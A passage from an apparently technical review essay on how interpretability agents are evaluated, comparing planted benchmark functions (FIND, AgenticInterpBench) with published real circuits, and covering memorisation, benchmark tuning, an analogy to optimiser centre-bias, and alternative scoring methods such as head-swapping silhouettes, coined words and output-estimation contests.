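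This habit would do little harm on AgenticInterpBench, where each listed component carries out a step of the program. HyVE's standard instructions even include the statement that earlier work has identified the listed components as causally relevant. In the addition circuit, four of the ten components barely matter. Gemini misdescribed seven of the ten, so at least three of its errors were on components that do matter.

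A researcher who chose a model by its description and task scores on planted functions would have picked Gemini, which was by far the worst of the three on the real circuit. This resembles the hypothetical example of agents A and B, except that the cause here seems to be misleading evidence rather than a shortage of words. Planted and real components differ in several ways, so a change in an agent's score between them cannot be attributed to describability alone.

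### One published circuit is weak evidence

Ten components from one circuit give much less information than ten components from ten different networks. The five transfer heads have closely related functions, and the four redundant components all have no effect. An agent that recognizes these two facts has most of what it needs to describe nine of the ten. Similarly, one mistaken assumption about what counts as causal evidence can make several descriptions wrong at once. Gemini's failure might come from a general weakness or from something specific to this circuit.

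The reference answers are not fully independent of the agent either. The original study explained the circuit as a whole but not the role of each component, so Khan and colleagues worked out the roles themselves. Using 99 sums that Llama-3-8B answers correctly, they removed or replaced each component's output and examined where the attention heads attend. HyVE can run the same kinds of experiment. If these experiments are misleading about a component, the researchers and the agent could reach the same wrong description.

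Addition is also a familiar task, and "carries the second number to the end" is easy to put into words. The good results for Claude and GPT-5.4 are therefore weak evidence of how they would do on components that have no short description. The models are unlikely to have answered from memory, because the original study appeared after the reported end of their training data.

The comparison also cannot show whether a model that fails on planted circuits would fail on real ones too. Khan and colleagues left out Qwen, the only model whose results could have tested this, because it had done so badly on the benchmark.

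### Repeating six published analyses

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested an agent on six real circuits from four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, tried to reproduce the published explanation of each circuit. The circuits perform tasks such as completing a sentence about Mary and John, expanding acronyms and keeping track of which object is in which box.

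The agent received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components. For each component, it proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments and read the results, repeating this process for an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. In the one-shot baseline, the same language model wrote a description directly from the results of a fixed set of experiments.

Both systems came reasonably close to the published explanations, but neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the baseline, so choosing its own experiments gave it no clear advantage. GPT-4 also gained no clear advantage from choosing its own experiments on FIND's topic functions once it had exemplars. In both cases, the evidence supplied at the start may already have contained most of what was needed to score well.

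The scoring was fairly coarse. The original studies had sorted each circuit's components by role into two to seven groups, and GPT-5 matched the agent's description of a component to one of those groups. A description only had to be closer to the right group than to the others, and on the circuit with two groups, a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The agent did use its experiments to check whether a hypothesis held on new kinds of prompt, which *Pitfalls* regards as an advantage that scoring only the final answer cannot reward.

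The systems may also have scored well partly because Claude remembered a published analysis or guessed a plausible one. The test therefore gives an uncertain estimate of how well an agent would do on a circuit that nobody has explained.

### The "previous-token" head

Some disagreements between the agent and the published explanations seem to have arisen because the explanations were wrong. An earlier study had described attention head 2.6 in the language model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* then examined the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

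The label has some basis, because a head that attended most to a random token in a 50-token passage would rarely land on the previous one. But using the label to predict which token received the most attention would give a wrong answer more often than a right one. An agent that accurately reported this inconsistency could lose marks for disagreeing with the reference.

Planted circuits largely avoid this problem. If a RASP program contains an instruction to copy the previous token, the compiler builds an attention head that does so on every valid input. In a trained network, researchers name a head for what it does on the inputs they observe, and it may do something else on other inputs. *Pitfalls* reports a similar problem in the box-tracking circuit, where several of a large group of "value fetcher" heads did not consistently behave as described.

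Published circuits are also a favourable sample of real components. Researchers tend to study tasks with short prompts and one clear answer, and they have more reason to publish a circuit once they can explain what its parts do. A circuit that nobody could explain would probably not appear in a set of known answers. An agent's results on published circuits therefore come from the more describable part of a network. An agent that did equally well on planted and published circuits could still do much worse on components picked at random.

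Rott Shaham and colleagues avoided this selection by sampling their real neurons at random, but their scoring relied on images that someone could request in words. The circuit studies can score behaviour that no image prompt would express, but only in circuits that researchers had already explained. Neither approach fully covers the components that are hardest to describe.

### Finding a feature from its name

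*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real sparse autoencoder features, but reversed the usual task of describing a given feature. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or clinical symptom reports, and has to find the feature that best represents it. In each of the 20 tasks, it searches a dictionary of 131,072 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an openly available Google model.

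The agent writes short texts and submits up to 64 at a time. It can look up which features respond most strongly to them, or measure specific candidate features. To find a feature for Portuguese, for example, it might compare a Portuguese sentence with its Spanish translation and with an English sentence about Portugal. Finally, it submits a single feature as its answer.

Three scores compare that feature with one that experts had chosen, mostly with the help of Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features:

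- Rank measures how prominent the feature is among all 131,072 when the model reads text that expresses the concept. If r is the submitted feature's average rank and e is the expert feature's, the score is 100 × 2e / (r + e). The expert feature always scores 100, and a feature ranked three times further down scores 50.
- Selectivity measures how reliably the feature responds more to texts that express the concept than to other texts, including deliberately confusing ones. Zero means no better than chance, and 100 means perfect separation.
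- Steering measures what happens when researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes. A language model rates how strongly the output expresses the concept, and the score is the improvement over the better of two controls, as a percentage of the rating scale.

| | Expert choice | Best agent | Weakest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) | 50.27 |
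| Rank | 100.00 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 46.92 |
| Selectivity | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 83.36 |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 20.54 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts but much worse at finding features that change what the model writes. The gap in steering may partly result from how the comparison was set up. Some of the expert features came from public steering presets, so people had already selected them for steering. Tan and colleagues also tuned the steering strength separately for the agents' features but left the expert features at their preset strengths. Still, the result fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a good description of when a neuron is active may reveal little about its effects.

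Many of the agents' mistakes came from misreading the evidence rather than from difficulty describing it. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 tested a sentence in three languages and then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). The same model reasoned well on another task. After finding a feature that responded to sentences about cats, it tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw strong responses to both, and concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" rather than the animal.

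Real features also don't match names one to one. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the test texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the expert feature, at 88.8 against 85.0. It still scored only 4 for rank, because it responded weakly and came about 49 times further down the list. Both features could reasonably be called "Portuguese". In FIND, by contrast, the prompt that defines a function determines what it should be called.

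Each of the 20 concepts had a name, and experts had already found a feature to match it. Starting from a name excludes the hardest case, a feature without one, because there would be nothing to tell the agent to look for. An agent given the word "Portuguese" knows what texts to write, but if it were given only feature number 41424, the expert choice for Portuguese, it would have to discover which property of text made the feature respond. Even that would be one of the easier features to describe, since a single word covers it. Tan and colleagues leave discovery without a given concept to future work.

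## Does reusing a benchmark tune agents to its function families?

Reusing a benchmark could tune interpretability agents to its function families, but this has not been observed with planted functions. Researchers seem to have reused FIND very little, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained an interpretability agent on planted functions. There is direct evidence that language models remember published circuits. Research on optimisation also shows that a field can run into serious problems when it tests its methods on the same few functions for years.

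### Recall, tuning and selection

An agent's score can rise through recall if a language model's training data contain the benchmark's answers, through tuning if researchers adjust a model or its instructions to the template behind a function family, or through selection if researchers try several methods and keep the ones that score well. Selection can favour methods that fit a benchmark's quirks even if no model has seen its functions.

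Agents tend to miss FIND's arachnids function, but a model that had read FIND's files might remember that arachnids are on the list of topics. A researcher could tune an agent by instructing it to begin with one word from each of several hundred Wikidata categories. Or a team might try two search tools, one that works through named subjects and one that varies spelling, and drop the spelling tool because it never helps on FIND's topics. The spelling tool might have worked better for a neuron that responds to the letters "cat".

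A benchmark with a generator can produce new functions for every test, which prevents recall because the functions did not exist when the model was trained. But researchers can still tune a method to the template, and a method they selected for that reason will suit the new functions too. For example, if the new topic is beekeeping, trying one word from each Wikidata category will probably still find it. A fresh set does remove any part of the method's lead that came from luck.

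An agent could be tuned very precisely to FIND's numeric functions. When Schwettmann and colleagues corrupt a function on a limited stretch of inputs, the stretch starts between −100 and 100 and is 5 to 20 units long. An agent that tests every fifth whole number from −100 to 100 makes 41 queries and is certain to land inside the corrupted stretch of any such function the generator produces. That guarantee would not hold for a real component whose odd behaviour covers a narrower range of inputs.

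### Claude's memory of a published circuit

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could recall the "Mary and John" circuit. The model received the circuit's name and one example sentence, but no experimental results or web access, and had to list the circuit's attention heads and what each one does.

The reference answer contained 18 heads in six groups. Claude's list matched four of those groups exactly, including the three heads that copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. For the heads that detect a repeated name, Claude listed the correct three and two that don't belong in that group.

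GPT-5, the judge in the same study, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately. It named two of the three copying heads and one of the four that steer the model away from the repeated name. A judge that can recall the published account might use it to fill gaps in a vague description and match that description to the right group, though *Pitfalls* did not test this.

None of this was obvious from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms. One exception was the one-shot baseline's description of head 9.9 as a "name mover", the term the original researchers coined. Both systems also made mistakes, even though the underlying model could list most of the answer on request. Checking for copied wording or suspiciously perfect scores would therefore have revealed very little.

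A model that doesn't remember a circuit may still be able to guess it. When asked several times about the box-tracking circuit, Claude replied that it did not recognise the circuit and could not name its heads. But it then used the example sentence to propose a mechanism in which some heads link each object to its box, others pass this information along, and later heads find the box in question and copy its object. The original researchers had reported broadly the same mechanism.

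Claude's guess about location was much worse. It suggested that the final step in circuits of this kind usually happens in layers 8 to 11, but the heads that fetch the object in this model are in layers 14 to 29. It had apparently inferred the mechanism from the task rather than remembered it. New sentences about boxes would not prevent this kind of guess. *Pitfalls* adds that researchers have documented only a few such behaviours, which leaves an agent fewer plausible answers to choose from.

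### Mixing noise into the evidence

Claude could recite the "Mary and John" circuit, but that does not prove that it did so during the test. *Pitfalls* therefore corrupted the experimental results and measured how accuracy changed. Corruption should lower the accuracy of a system that relies on the evidence, but not of one that recites an answer.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The system requests an experiment, and the software runs it correctly. The result is a list of numbers, such as how much attention a head pays to each word.
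2. The software shuffles these numbers at random, so that each word receives a value that belongs to some other word.
3. The system gets a blend of the two lists:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 the results are clean, and at α = 1 they are pure noise. *Pitfalls* applied the same formula to the logit lens probabilities and to the changes in probability when an agent overwrites a component's output. It ran both the agent and the one-shot baseline at α = 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, three times each.

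Here is an invented example, for a head that attends mainly to the recipient's name.

| Word | Original | Shuffled | Blend at α = 0.6 | Blend at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| John | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| store | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| gave | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| drink | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell substantially for both systems. Memory alone cannot explain the fall, because a system that recited the answer would have been as accurate with pure noise.

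The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. In the invented example, "store" already gets more attention than "Mary" at α = 0.6, so an agent that trusted this one result would be wrong. But if the software shuffles each result separately, the false peak will usually move to a different word in the next sentence, while the recipient's name will always keep at least 0.32. An agent could then find the pattern by comparing ten sentences, without remembering the circuit, but one that did remember it could also take the 0.35 for "Mary" as confirmation of what it already believed.

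Claude may have both remembered the circuit and used the evidence. A remembered description starts with a high probability, so weak evidence is enough to settle on it, and accuracy would fall only when the noise had hidden even the weak evidence. The drop in accuracy above 0.7 therefore shows that Claude used the evidence, but not that it could have reached the same answer from the evidence alone. A useful control would add the same noise to a circuit Claude cannot have read about. If accuracy on that circuit fell at much lower noise, memory was probably keeping accuracy high on the famous one. *Pitfalls* ran the noise experiment only on the "Mary and John" task.

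Khan and colleagues left two tasks based on this circuit out of AgenticInterpBench. They argue that their remaining circuits carry less risk because the answers come from the underlying programs and the tasks are varied. This protection will probably weaken with time, because they have released the benchmark, their code and their prompts, and a future model could train on all three.

### What a model could remember of FIND

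FIND has been public for much longer. Schwettmann and colleagues released all of its function files, with their metadata, in a download dated 13 June 2023. Their code repository contains the generator, the complete dialogues between agents and functions, and the trained judge with its training data. The prompt for each topic function includes the topic's name, so the answers for these functions are in plain text. They could be in the training data of any model trained on web data since 2023. The recall tests in *Pitfalls* covered published circuits, not FIND, so they don't show whether this happened.

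Memorising FIND would help an agent in a different way from memorising a circuit. An agent studying head 9.9 of GPT-2 small knows which head it is studying and can recall what researchers wrote about it. FIND's instructions do not identify the function, so an agent that had memorised the benchmark could recall only what kinds of answer are possible.

Knowing the list of topics would still help an agent a lot. If the answer is one of 140 equally likely topics, the correct one reaches even odds after about seven yes-or-no queries that each yield a full bit. A topic that initially seemed a one-in-a-million possibility would need about 20 such queries. The agent would also know to try "spider" and "lighthouse" early. New topics would remove this advantage until someone published them.

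Memorizing the numeric functions seems less of a concern, since a model would have to store the exact parameters of a thousand curves. It could more realistically remember the short list of curve types, which would still apply if the parameters were redrawn.

### Training on planted functions

Wei and colleagues' CodeARC gives the closest available example of training a model for this sort of task. They started with 50 Python functions that were not in the test set and had GPT-4o write 10,000 new, similar ones. After they removed functions that failed to run or had duplicate names, 5,405 remained.

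GPT-4o then acted as a teacher. For each function, it made queries, explained them and wrote a program as usual, except that it could see the function's code. Wei and colleagues told it to choose informative inputs and to write the full program only once the answers so far were enough to infer it. They trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to imitate these transcripts without seeing the hidden code.

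| | Before training | After training | Points gained | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With function names | 19.3% | 25.3% | 6.0 | 31% |
| Without function names | 13.7% | 15.0% | 1.3 | 9.5% |

On a benchmark of 1,114 functions, the gain without names is about 14 functions, which could partly be chance. The gain with names is about 67 functions, too large for chance alone to explain.

If the training had mainly taught the model to choose better queries, the two gains should have been more alike. Instead, the model may have learned to turn a name such as is_palindrome into a program, a skill that would be useless on a neuron without a name. The teacher may have encouraged this because it already knew each answer. Its transcripts illustrate a known solution, and a model that imitates them may learn to give an answer before the evidence supports it. A less worrying explanation is that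 Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, could not solve a function without the help of a name even when it chose better queries.

These results do not show whether the training tuned the model to a function family. Both the training and test sets consist of short Python functions, and Wei and colleagues' main results include no test on anything else. Distinguishing a general skill from tuning would require testing the trained model on a different kind of hidden system, such as FIND's topics. If the training improved its performance there as well, the model would have learned something about experimenting.

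Schwettmann and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning could improve interpretability agents, but they didn't fine-tune the agents they tested. They did train FIND's judge, which matched true descriptions to outputs more accurately than GPT-4, a far stronger model in general. So some training can make a modest model very good at a task involving FIND's function families, although judging a description is much easier than discovering one.

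Instructions can tune an agent to a benchmark without any training. FIND's prompt for numeric functions reveals that a function may combine several operations and may behave differently on some interval, both features of the generator. This seems fair when every agent gets the same prompt, but an agent that relies on such hints may do worse on a component without them.

Khan and colleagues deliberately avoided one form of this tuning by withholding AgenticInterpBench's five tags from HyVE until it had finished testing its hypotheses about every component. They acknowledge that showing the tags earlier might have produced descriptions that fit the tags better, but they wanted the agent to reason freely and to work on circuits without such tags.

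### Keeping the methods that score well

Selection has one part that comes from luck and another that comes from the benchmark's design. The luck is easy to estimate. Suppose 20 equally good methods can each solve three-quarters of the tasks on a benchmark of 84, the size of AgenticInterpBench. The standard error of each score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 84) ≈ 0.047.

The highest of 20 independent scores is typically about 1.9 standard errors above the true value, so the winner would look about 9 points better than it is. On a benchmark with FIND's 2,275 functions and a success rate of about one half, the same calculation gives only 2 points. Both figures are probably too high because methods tend to fail on the same functions, so their scores are not independent. In either case, a retest on new functions would reveal the exaggeration.

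Adding more functions does not fix the part of the problem that comes from the benchmark's design. In the invented example of agents A and B, A would still score higher on a million new functions in the same proportions, although B was better on real components. If other researchers then built on A, their agents could inherit its weakness on unnamed functions.

Tuning agents to a benchmark's function families takes repeated use, and there seems to have been little of it so far. Rott Shaham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on FIND, built new synthetic neurons to test MAIA. Khan and colleagues discuss FIND as related work but did not test HyVE on it, and *Pitfalls* used published circuits. Compiled transformers have a longer history of reuse, but AgenticInterpBench added its written descriptions only in 2026, so developers have not spent years competing to build agents that match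 them.

Selection can also happen within a single project, when a team tries out versions of its agent on the benchmark before publishing one. A citation count would not include this reuse.

### Optimisers that look in the middle

Optimisation researchers have been reusing benchmarks for much longer, and their field can serve as an analogy. An optimiser searches for the input that minimises a function. Evolutionary optimisers do this by varying a group of candidate inputs and keeping the best. For years, researchers have compared these methods on a small set of classic test functions.

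Jakub Kůdela pointed out a flaw in this practice in *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods* (2022) and examined 90 methods for it in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023). Of the 13 classic functions he used, eight have their lowest point at the centre of the permitted range and four have it very close by. A method that pulls its candidates towards the centre will therefore do very well on nearly all of them, even if it searches poorly elsewhere.

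To detect such methods, Kůdela moved each function sideways by 10 per cent of its range, so that f(x) became f(x + s). The shifted function has the same shape and should be about as hard as the original. He ran every method 20 times on each version and divided the average error on the shifted version by the average error on the original. He combined the 13 ratios into a geometric mean, which is the 13th root of their product and limits the influence of any single extreme ratio. A method without the bias should score about 1, and Kůdela counted any method scoring above 10 as biased.

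Two of the methods show what the test can reveal: LSHADE, the basis of many of the best entries in recent competitions, and the Runge Kutta Optimizer, which dates from 2021. Rastrigin is one of the functions with its lowest point at the centre, and Schwefel 2.26 is the only one of the 13 whose lowest point is far from the centre.

| | LSHADE | Runge Kutta Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Error on Rastrigin, original | 10.8 | 0.00000001 or less |
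| Error on Rastrigin, shifted | 11.0 | 29.9 |
| Error on Schwefel 2.26, original | 164 | 4,190 |
| Geometric mean of the 13 ratios | 1.03 | 73,600 |

The newer method looks perfect on the original Rastrigin function, but after a small shift its error is nearly three times LSHADE's. The result for Schwefel 2.26 suggested a problem even without a shift, but that was one function among 13.

Of the 90 methods, 47 were biased. The earliest of these was from 2012, and 24 of the 26 methods published from 2020 to 2022 had the bias. Some researchers still use the popular Grey Wolf Optimizer as a standard of comparison, even though researchers have known since 2019 that it is defective.

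Kůdela's results do not prove that reuse caused the bias. Some designers may have built in a pull towards the centre on purpose, and others may have kept it because it raised their scores, without understanding why. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that a bias of this kind can spread widely through a field that relies on a flawed set of tests.

Like these classic functions, planted functions have a regularity that real problems may lack. The classic functions have their lowest point near the centre, and FIND's topics have a catalogued name. Producing more functions of the same type would not remove either regularity. Kůdela found the bias by moving the lowest point, much as Shojaee and colleagues rearranged familiar equations to make recall harder.

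The shortcut is much weaker in FIND. An optimiser can solve eight of the classic functions just by trying the centre, whereas an agent that expects a catalogued subject has a shorter search but still has to find out which subject it is.

AgenticInterpBench's tags are closer to the optimisation case, because an agent can get most of them right by always guessing the most common tag for each type of component. New circuits compiled from similar programs would probably contain a similar mix of tags, so this strategy would still work. It would not help a researcher understand a circuit in a trained network, where a component may not fit any of the five tags.

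## How could tests include functions that are hard to put into words?

If researchers cannot put a function into words, they cannot write a correct description to compare with an agent's answer. Predictive scoring avoids this problem because it needs only the function's outputs. A test can also accept answers in other forms, or measure something that needs no description.

### Planting functions that nobody named

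The easiest way to make a function without first choosing a name for it is to generate it randomly. A researcher could turn each word into a list of numbers, feed the list to a small network with random weights, and treat the output as a neuron's activation. The agent would experiment as usual, and the researcher would grade its description using predictive scoring.

FIND's small networks do not serve this purpose, because Schwettmann and colleagues trained each one to imitate a formula that already had a name.

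Predictive scoring can already identify neurons whose activity is barely predictable from a description. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from the text that activated each one most. It then used only each description to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. It sorted 56.5 per cent correctly for an ordinary small network (guessing would give 50 per cent) and 86.6 per cent for a sparse network, which allows only a few neurons to be active at once. It reached 66.7 per cent for an ordinary network as wide as the sparse one, so most of the improvement came from the limit on active neurons.

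A score near 50 per cent may mean only that GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, missed a good description. With planted functions, a researcher could roughly check this by fitting a simple statistical model to the agent's own queries and their outputs. If the statistical model predicts new outputs well and the agent's description does not, the queries contained a pattern that the agent failed to express.

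Random networks also have two weaknesses as test functions. One is that some of their behaviour is easy to name, like the single-token features that Heap and colleagues found in randomised language models. The other is that there may be nothing to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to predict networks' behaviour from their weights, argues in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* that a randomly initialised network has no "structure" that an explanation would need to point out.

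Small trained networks avoid the second problem, because training gives them some structure. ARC's *AlgZoo* includes models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has interpreted. A researcher who doesn't know how one of these models works could still ask an agent to explain it, then score the explanation by how well it predicts the model's outputs.

### Code and structured patterns

Some functions are awkward to describe in English but easy to describe in another language. Huang and colleagues consider writing descriptions in a more exact kind of English to avoid the vagueness of ordinary ones. But readers would need training to interpret it, so the researchers suggest that a programming language might be better.

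Code also solves the marking problem because a computer can run it, as FIND does when scoring numeric and string functions. It suits arithmetic and spelling, but a program that recognises "words to do with food" would need a very long list or a language model.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a notation that falls between code and English. Its basic units are symbols, which match an exact string; lexemes, which match all forms of a word; and fields, which match anything in a category. A description can combine these units in sequence or as alternatives, make a unit optional, or restrict the whole pattern to a context. For instance, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m."

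GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions in this notation and in English for sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 and Gemma. The two kinds were about equally accurate. The structured descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, against 55 and 139 for two English methods. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature from different samples of text, its structured descriptions were identical 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent and zero for the English methods.

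This notation would shorten the descriptions of some components that respond to a combination of familiar things. It would help less with a component that responds to an unnamed category, because a field still needs an English label. Boggust and colleagues also report that features that mix many concepts often get incoherent descriptions, such as a long list of unrelated words and punctuation marks.

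### Examples and newly coined words

An agent could instead answer with a set of examples, and a second model could try to predict new cases from them. The agent could also coin a word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so people will need new words for some of the machines' concepts.

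They agree that existing words may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough, but say that a long description would be cumbersome to repeat and hard to combine with other ideas. For example, someone who had to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about a houseboat.

The method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary, represented at first by an arbitrary list of numbers. Training adjusts only those numbers, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent. The training data consists of prompts that contain the word, each with a pair of responses, one that fits the concept and one that does not.

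A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, compared coined words with sets of examples as ways to tell a model what kind of response to give. The three kinds tested were short responses, responses with more numbers, and responses to which Google's Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference response. The table shows how often the responses had the requested property.

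| Requested property | Five examples in the prompt | Coined word |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 92.2% | 73.6% |
| More numbers | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| More probable to Gemini | 28.1% | 66.7% |

Examples worked at least as well as the coined words for the two properties that are easy to describe, but much worse for the third. Nobody can easily say what makes Gemini assign a response a higher probability, so this is some evidence that a coined word can convey a concept that is hard to describe. However, this is only one such concept, and the coined words had the advantage of being trained on far more than five examples.

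A coined word does not explain anything to a person by itself, so Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked the model what its new words meant. They then replaced each word in the prompt with the model's explanation and measured whether the responses had the same property. They call this plug-in evaluation. It can score an explanation without a correct description to compare it with, because it compares the explanation's effect with that of the coined word.

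Across seven simple concepts, the coined words closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual responses and the training examples. Long explanations closed 83 per cent, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39 per cent. Some of these synonyms would mislead a person. For example, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for a coined word that produced single-sentence answers. But asking for "a lack answer" shortened its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses. Checking an explanation with a second language model might therefore not reveal that people would misunderstand it.

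Both papers taught models words for kinds of response. To apply the method to a component, researchers might amplify the component, train a word on the responses the model writes, and then score an agent's description by whether it has the same effect in a prompt as the word does.

### Swapping attention heads

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes a measure that doesn't require a correct description to compare against. The agent sorts a circuit's attention heads into groups whose members supposedly do the same job. If two heads in a group really do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output.

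An attention head has two parts that can be exchanged separately. The KQ part determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV part determines what information it passes on. For each pair of heads, *Pitfalls* swaps the KQ parts, compares the network's next-token probabilities before and after, and then does the same for the OV parts. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

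The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if the swap changes nothing. *Pitfalls* measures these distances on 40 example prompts per task.

A silhouette score then shows how well a grouping fits the distances. For one head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

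(b − a) / max(a, b).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the head scores 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score for each grouping, with results for the agent and the one-shot baseline averaged over repeated runs.

| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent | One-shot baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
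| "Mary and John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Random groups score below zero because the formula compares a head's own group with the nearest other group, which will often be closer by chance. The agent beat random grouping on all five circuits, but its average score never beat the experts'. Its best run beat the experts on three circuits, though picking the best of many runs favours the agent.

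On four of the five circuits, runs with higher silhouette scores tended to match the experts' published groupings better, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. On the Pythia circuit, the correlation was 0.03, no better than chance.

The test scores only how the agent groups heads, so an agent could group three heads correctly and still describe what they do incorrectly. Two heads that barely affect the output might also look alike, since swapping them would change little whatever their functions were. The method works only on attention heads, and the results leave out the one published circuit that includes MLP blocks. Large circuits also require many runs of the network. The 64 heads of the box-tracking circuit form 2,016 pairs, so testing two swaps per pair on 40 prompts takes about 161,000 runs.

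### Predicting averages from the weights

ARC uses a different measure that doesn't require describing the function in words. It tests whether someone who can read a network's weights can estimate its average output more accurately than someone who uses the same amount of computing to run it on random inputs. *Competing with sampling* presents outperforming random sampling as a more concrete goal than ARC's earlier ones.

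Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tried this on networks with random weights. Their method starts with statistics that describe the inputs as a whole, such as averages and how pairs of values vary together, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any input through the network. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it estimated the average output more accurately than sampling did over a very wide range of amounts of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

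A public contest now uses the same kind of task. Entrants receive a network's weights and predict the average activation of each neuron. The later rounds will offer at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest's host, AIcrowd, says trained networks are the ultimate goal but "remarkably hard", and that existing methods break down as networks get deeper.

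A researcher could have an interpretability agent write a program that estimates a neuron's average activation, then grade the agent on the accuracy of the estimate. The functions would not need names, and new random networks take almost no effort to generate. But an accurate estimate of the average does not show what the neuron responds to.

### Keeping whole families private

All these tests could still favour agents tuned to them. To check for this, benchmark maintainers could keep some function families private and report success on them separately. For example, developers might work with topics and factual relations, while the private test used spelling rules and small trained networks. Keeping only a few topics private would not reveal whether an agent was tuned to the topic template.

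An agent might score lower on the private families because they are harder, rather than because it was tuned to the public ones. A general-purpose agent that nobody had adapted to the benchmark could serve as a control. If the adapted agent's lead over the control shrank or disappeared on the private families, the adaptation probably helped only on the public ones.

The number of families matters more than the number of functions in each. Suppose an agent's true success rate varies between families with a standard deviation of 0.2. With five private families, the standard error of its average success rate is at least 0.2 / √5 ≈ 0.09, even with a thousand functions per family. Using twenty families would halve that minimum.

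Someone has to run a private test and keep its functions from leaking. If an agent runs on a company's servers, its queries go there too and could expose the functions. Published scores also reveal a little, because developers can keep whatever changes raised their scores, so the function families need replacing from time to time. FIND and AgenticInterpBench are both public, so a private test would need new functions.

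### Reporting success by class

A benchmark that contains both nameable and unnamed functions should report a separate score for each class, so that readers can weight the classes to match the components they care about. Functions must be sorted into these classes by something other than whether the tested agent succeeds, because otherwise "hard to describe" would just mean that the agent failed.

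Researchers could sort real features by counting the units in their structured descriptions, using Boggust and colleagues' notation. Boggust and colleagues counted these units for 1,000 features per layer and found that the average rose in later layers. Features with one unit could go in the first class, features with several in the second, and features that no description predicts well in the third. The third class would be provisional, because a better describer might find descriptions that predict some of its features well.

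Heap and colleagues' measure of token entropy does not depend on a description. It calculates what share of a feature's total activation falls on each token and then how widely those shares are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share for token i. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits. Low entropy is a good sign that a feature is easy to name, but high entropy is a poor sign that it is hard. A feature for animals would respond to many tokens and still have a one-word description.

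### A matched experiment

Scores for each class would still reflect both familiarity and complexity, as FIND's results do. An experiment could separate the two by using pairs of functions that differ only in familiarity.

One function in a pair might count the vowels in a word, while the other counts the letters e, h, n, r and s, which don't form a familiar category. Both run the same short program with different lists of five letters. The two sets of letters are about equally common in English text, so testing an ordinary word should reveal about as much about either function.

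The agent would get the same instructions and the same number of queries, say 30, for every function. It would then write a program, which would count as a success if it gave the right output for at least 90 per cent of a fixed set of new words. Running the programs removes the need for a judge, which might handle "vowels" more easily than an unfamiliar list. If the researchers wanted descriptions in English, they could check the judge by giving it the true descriptions of both sets.

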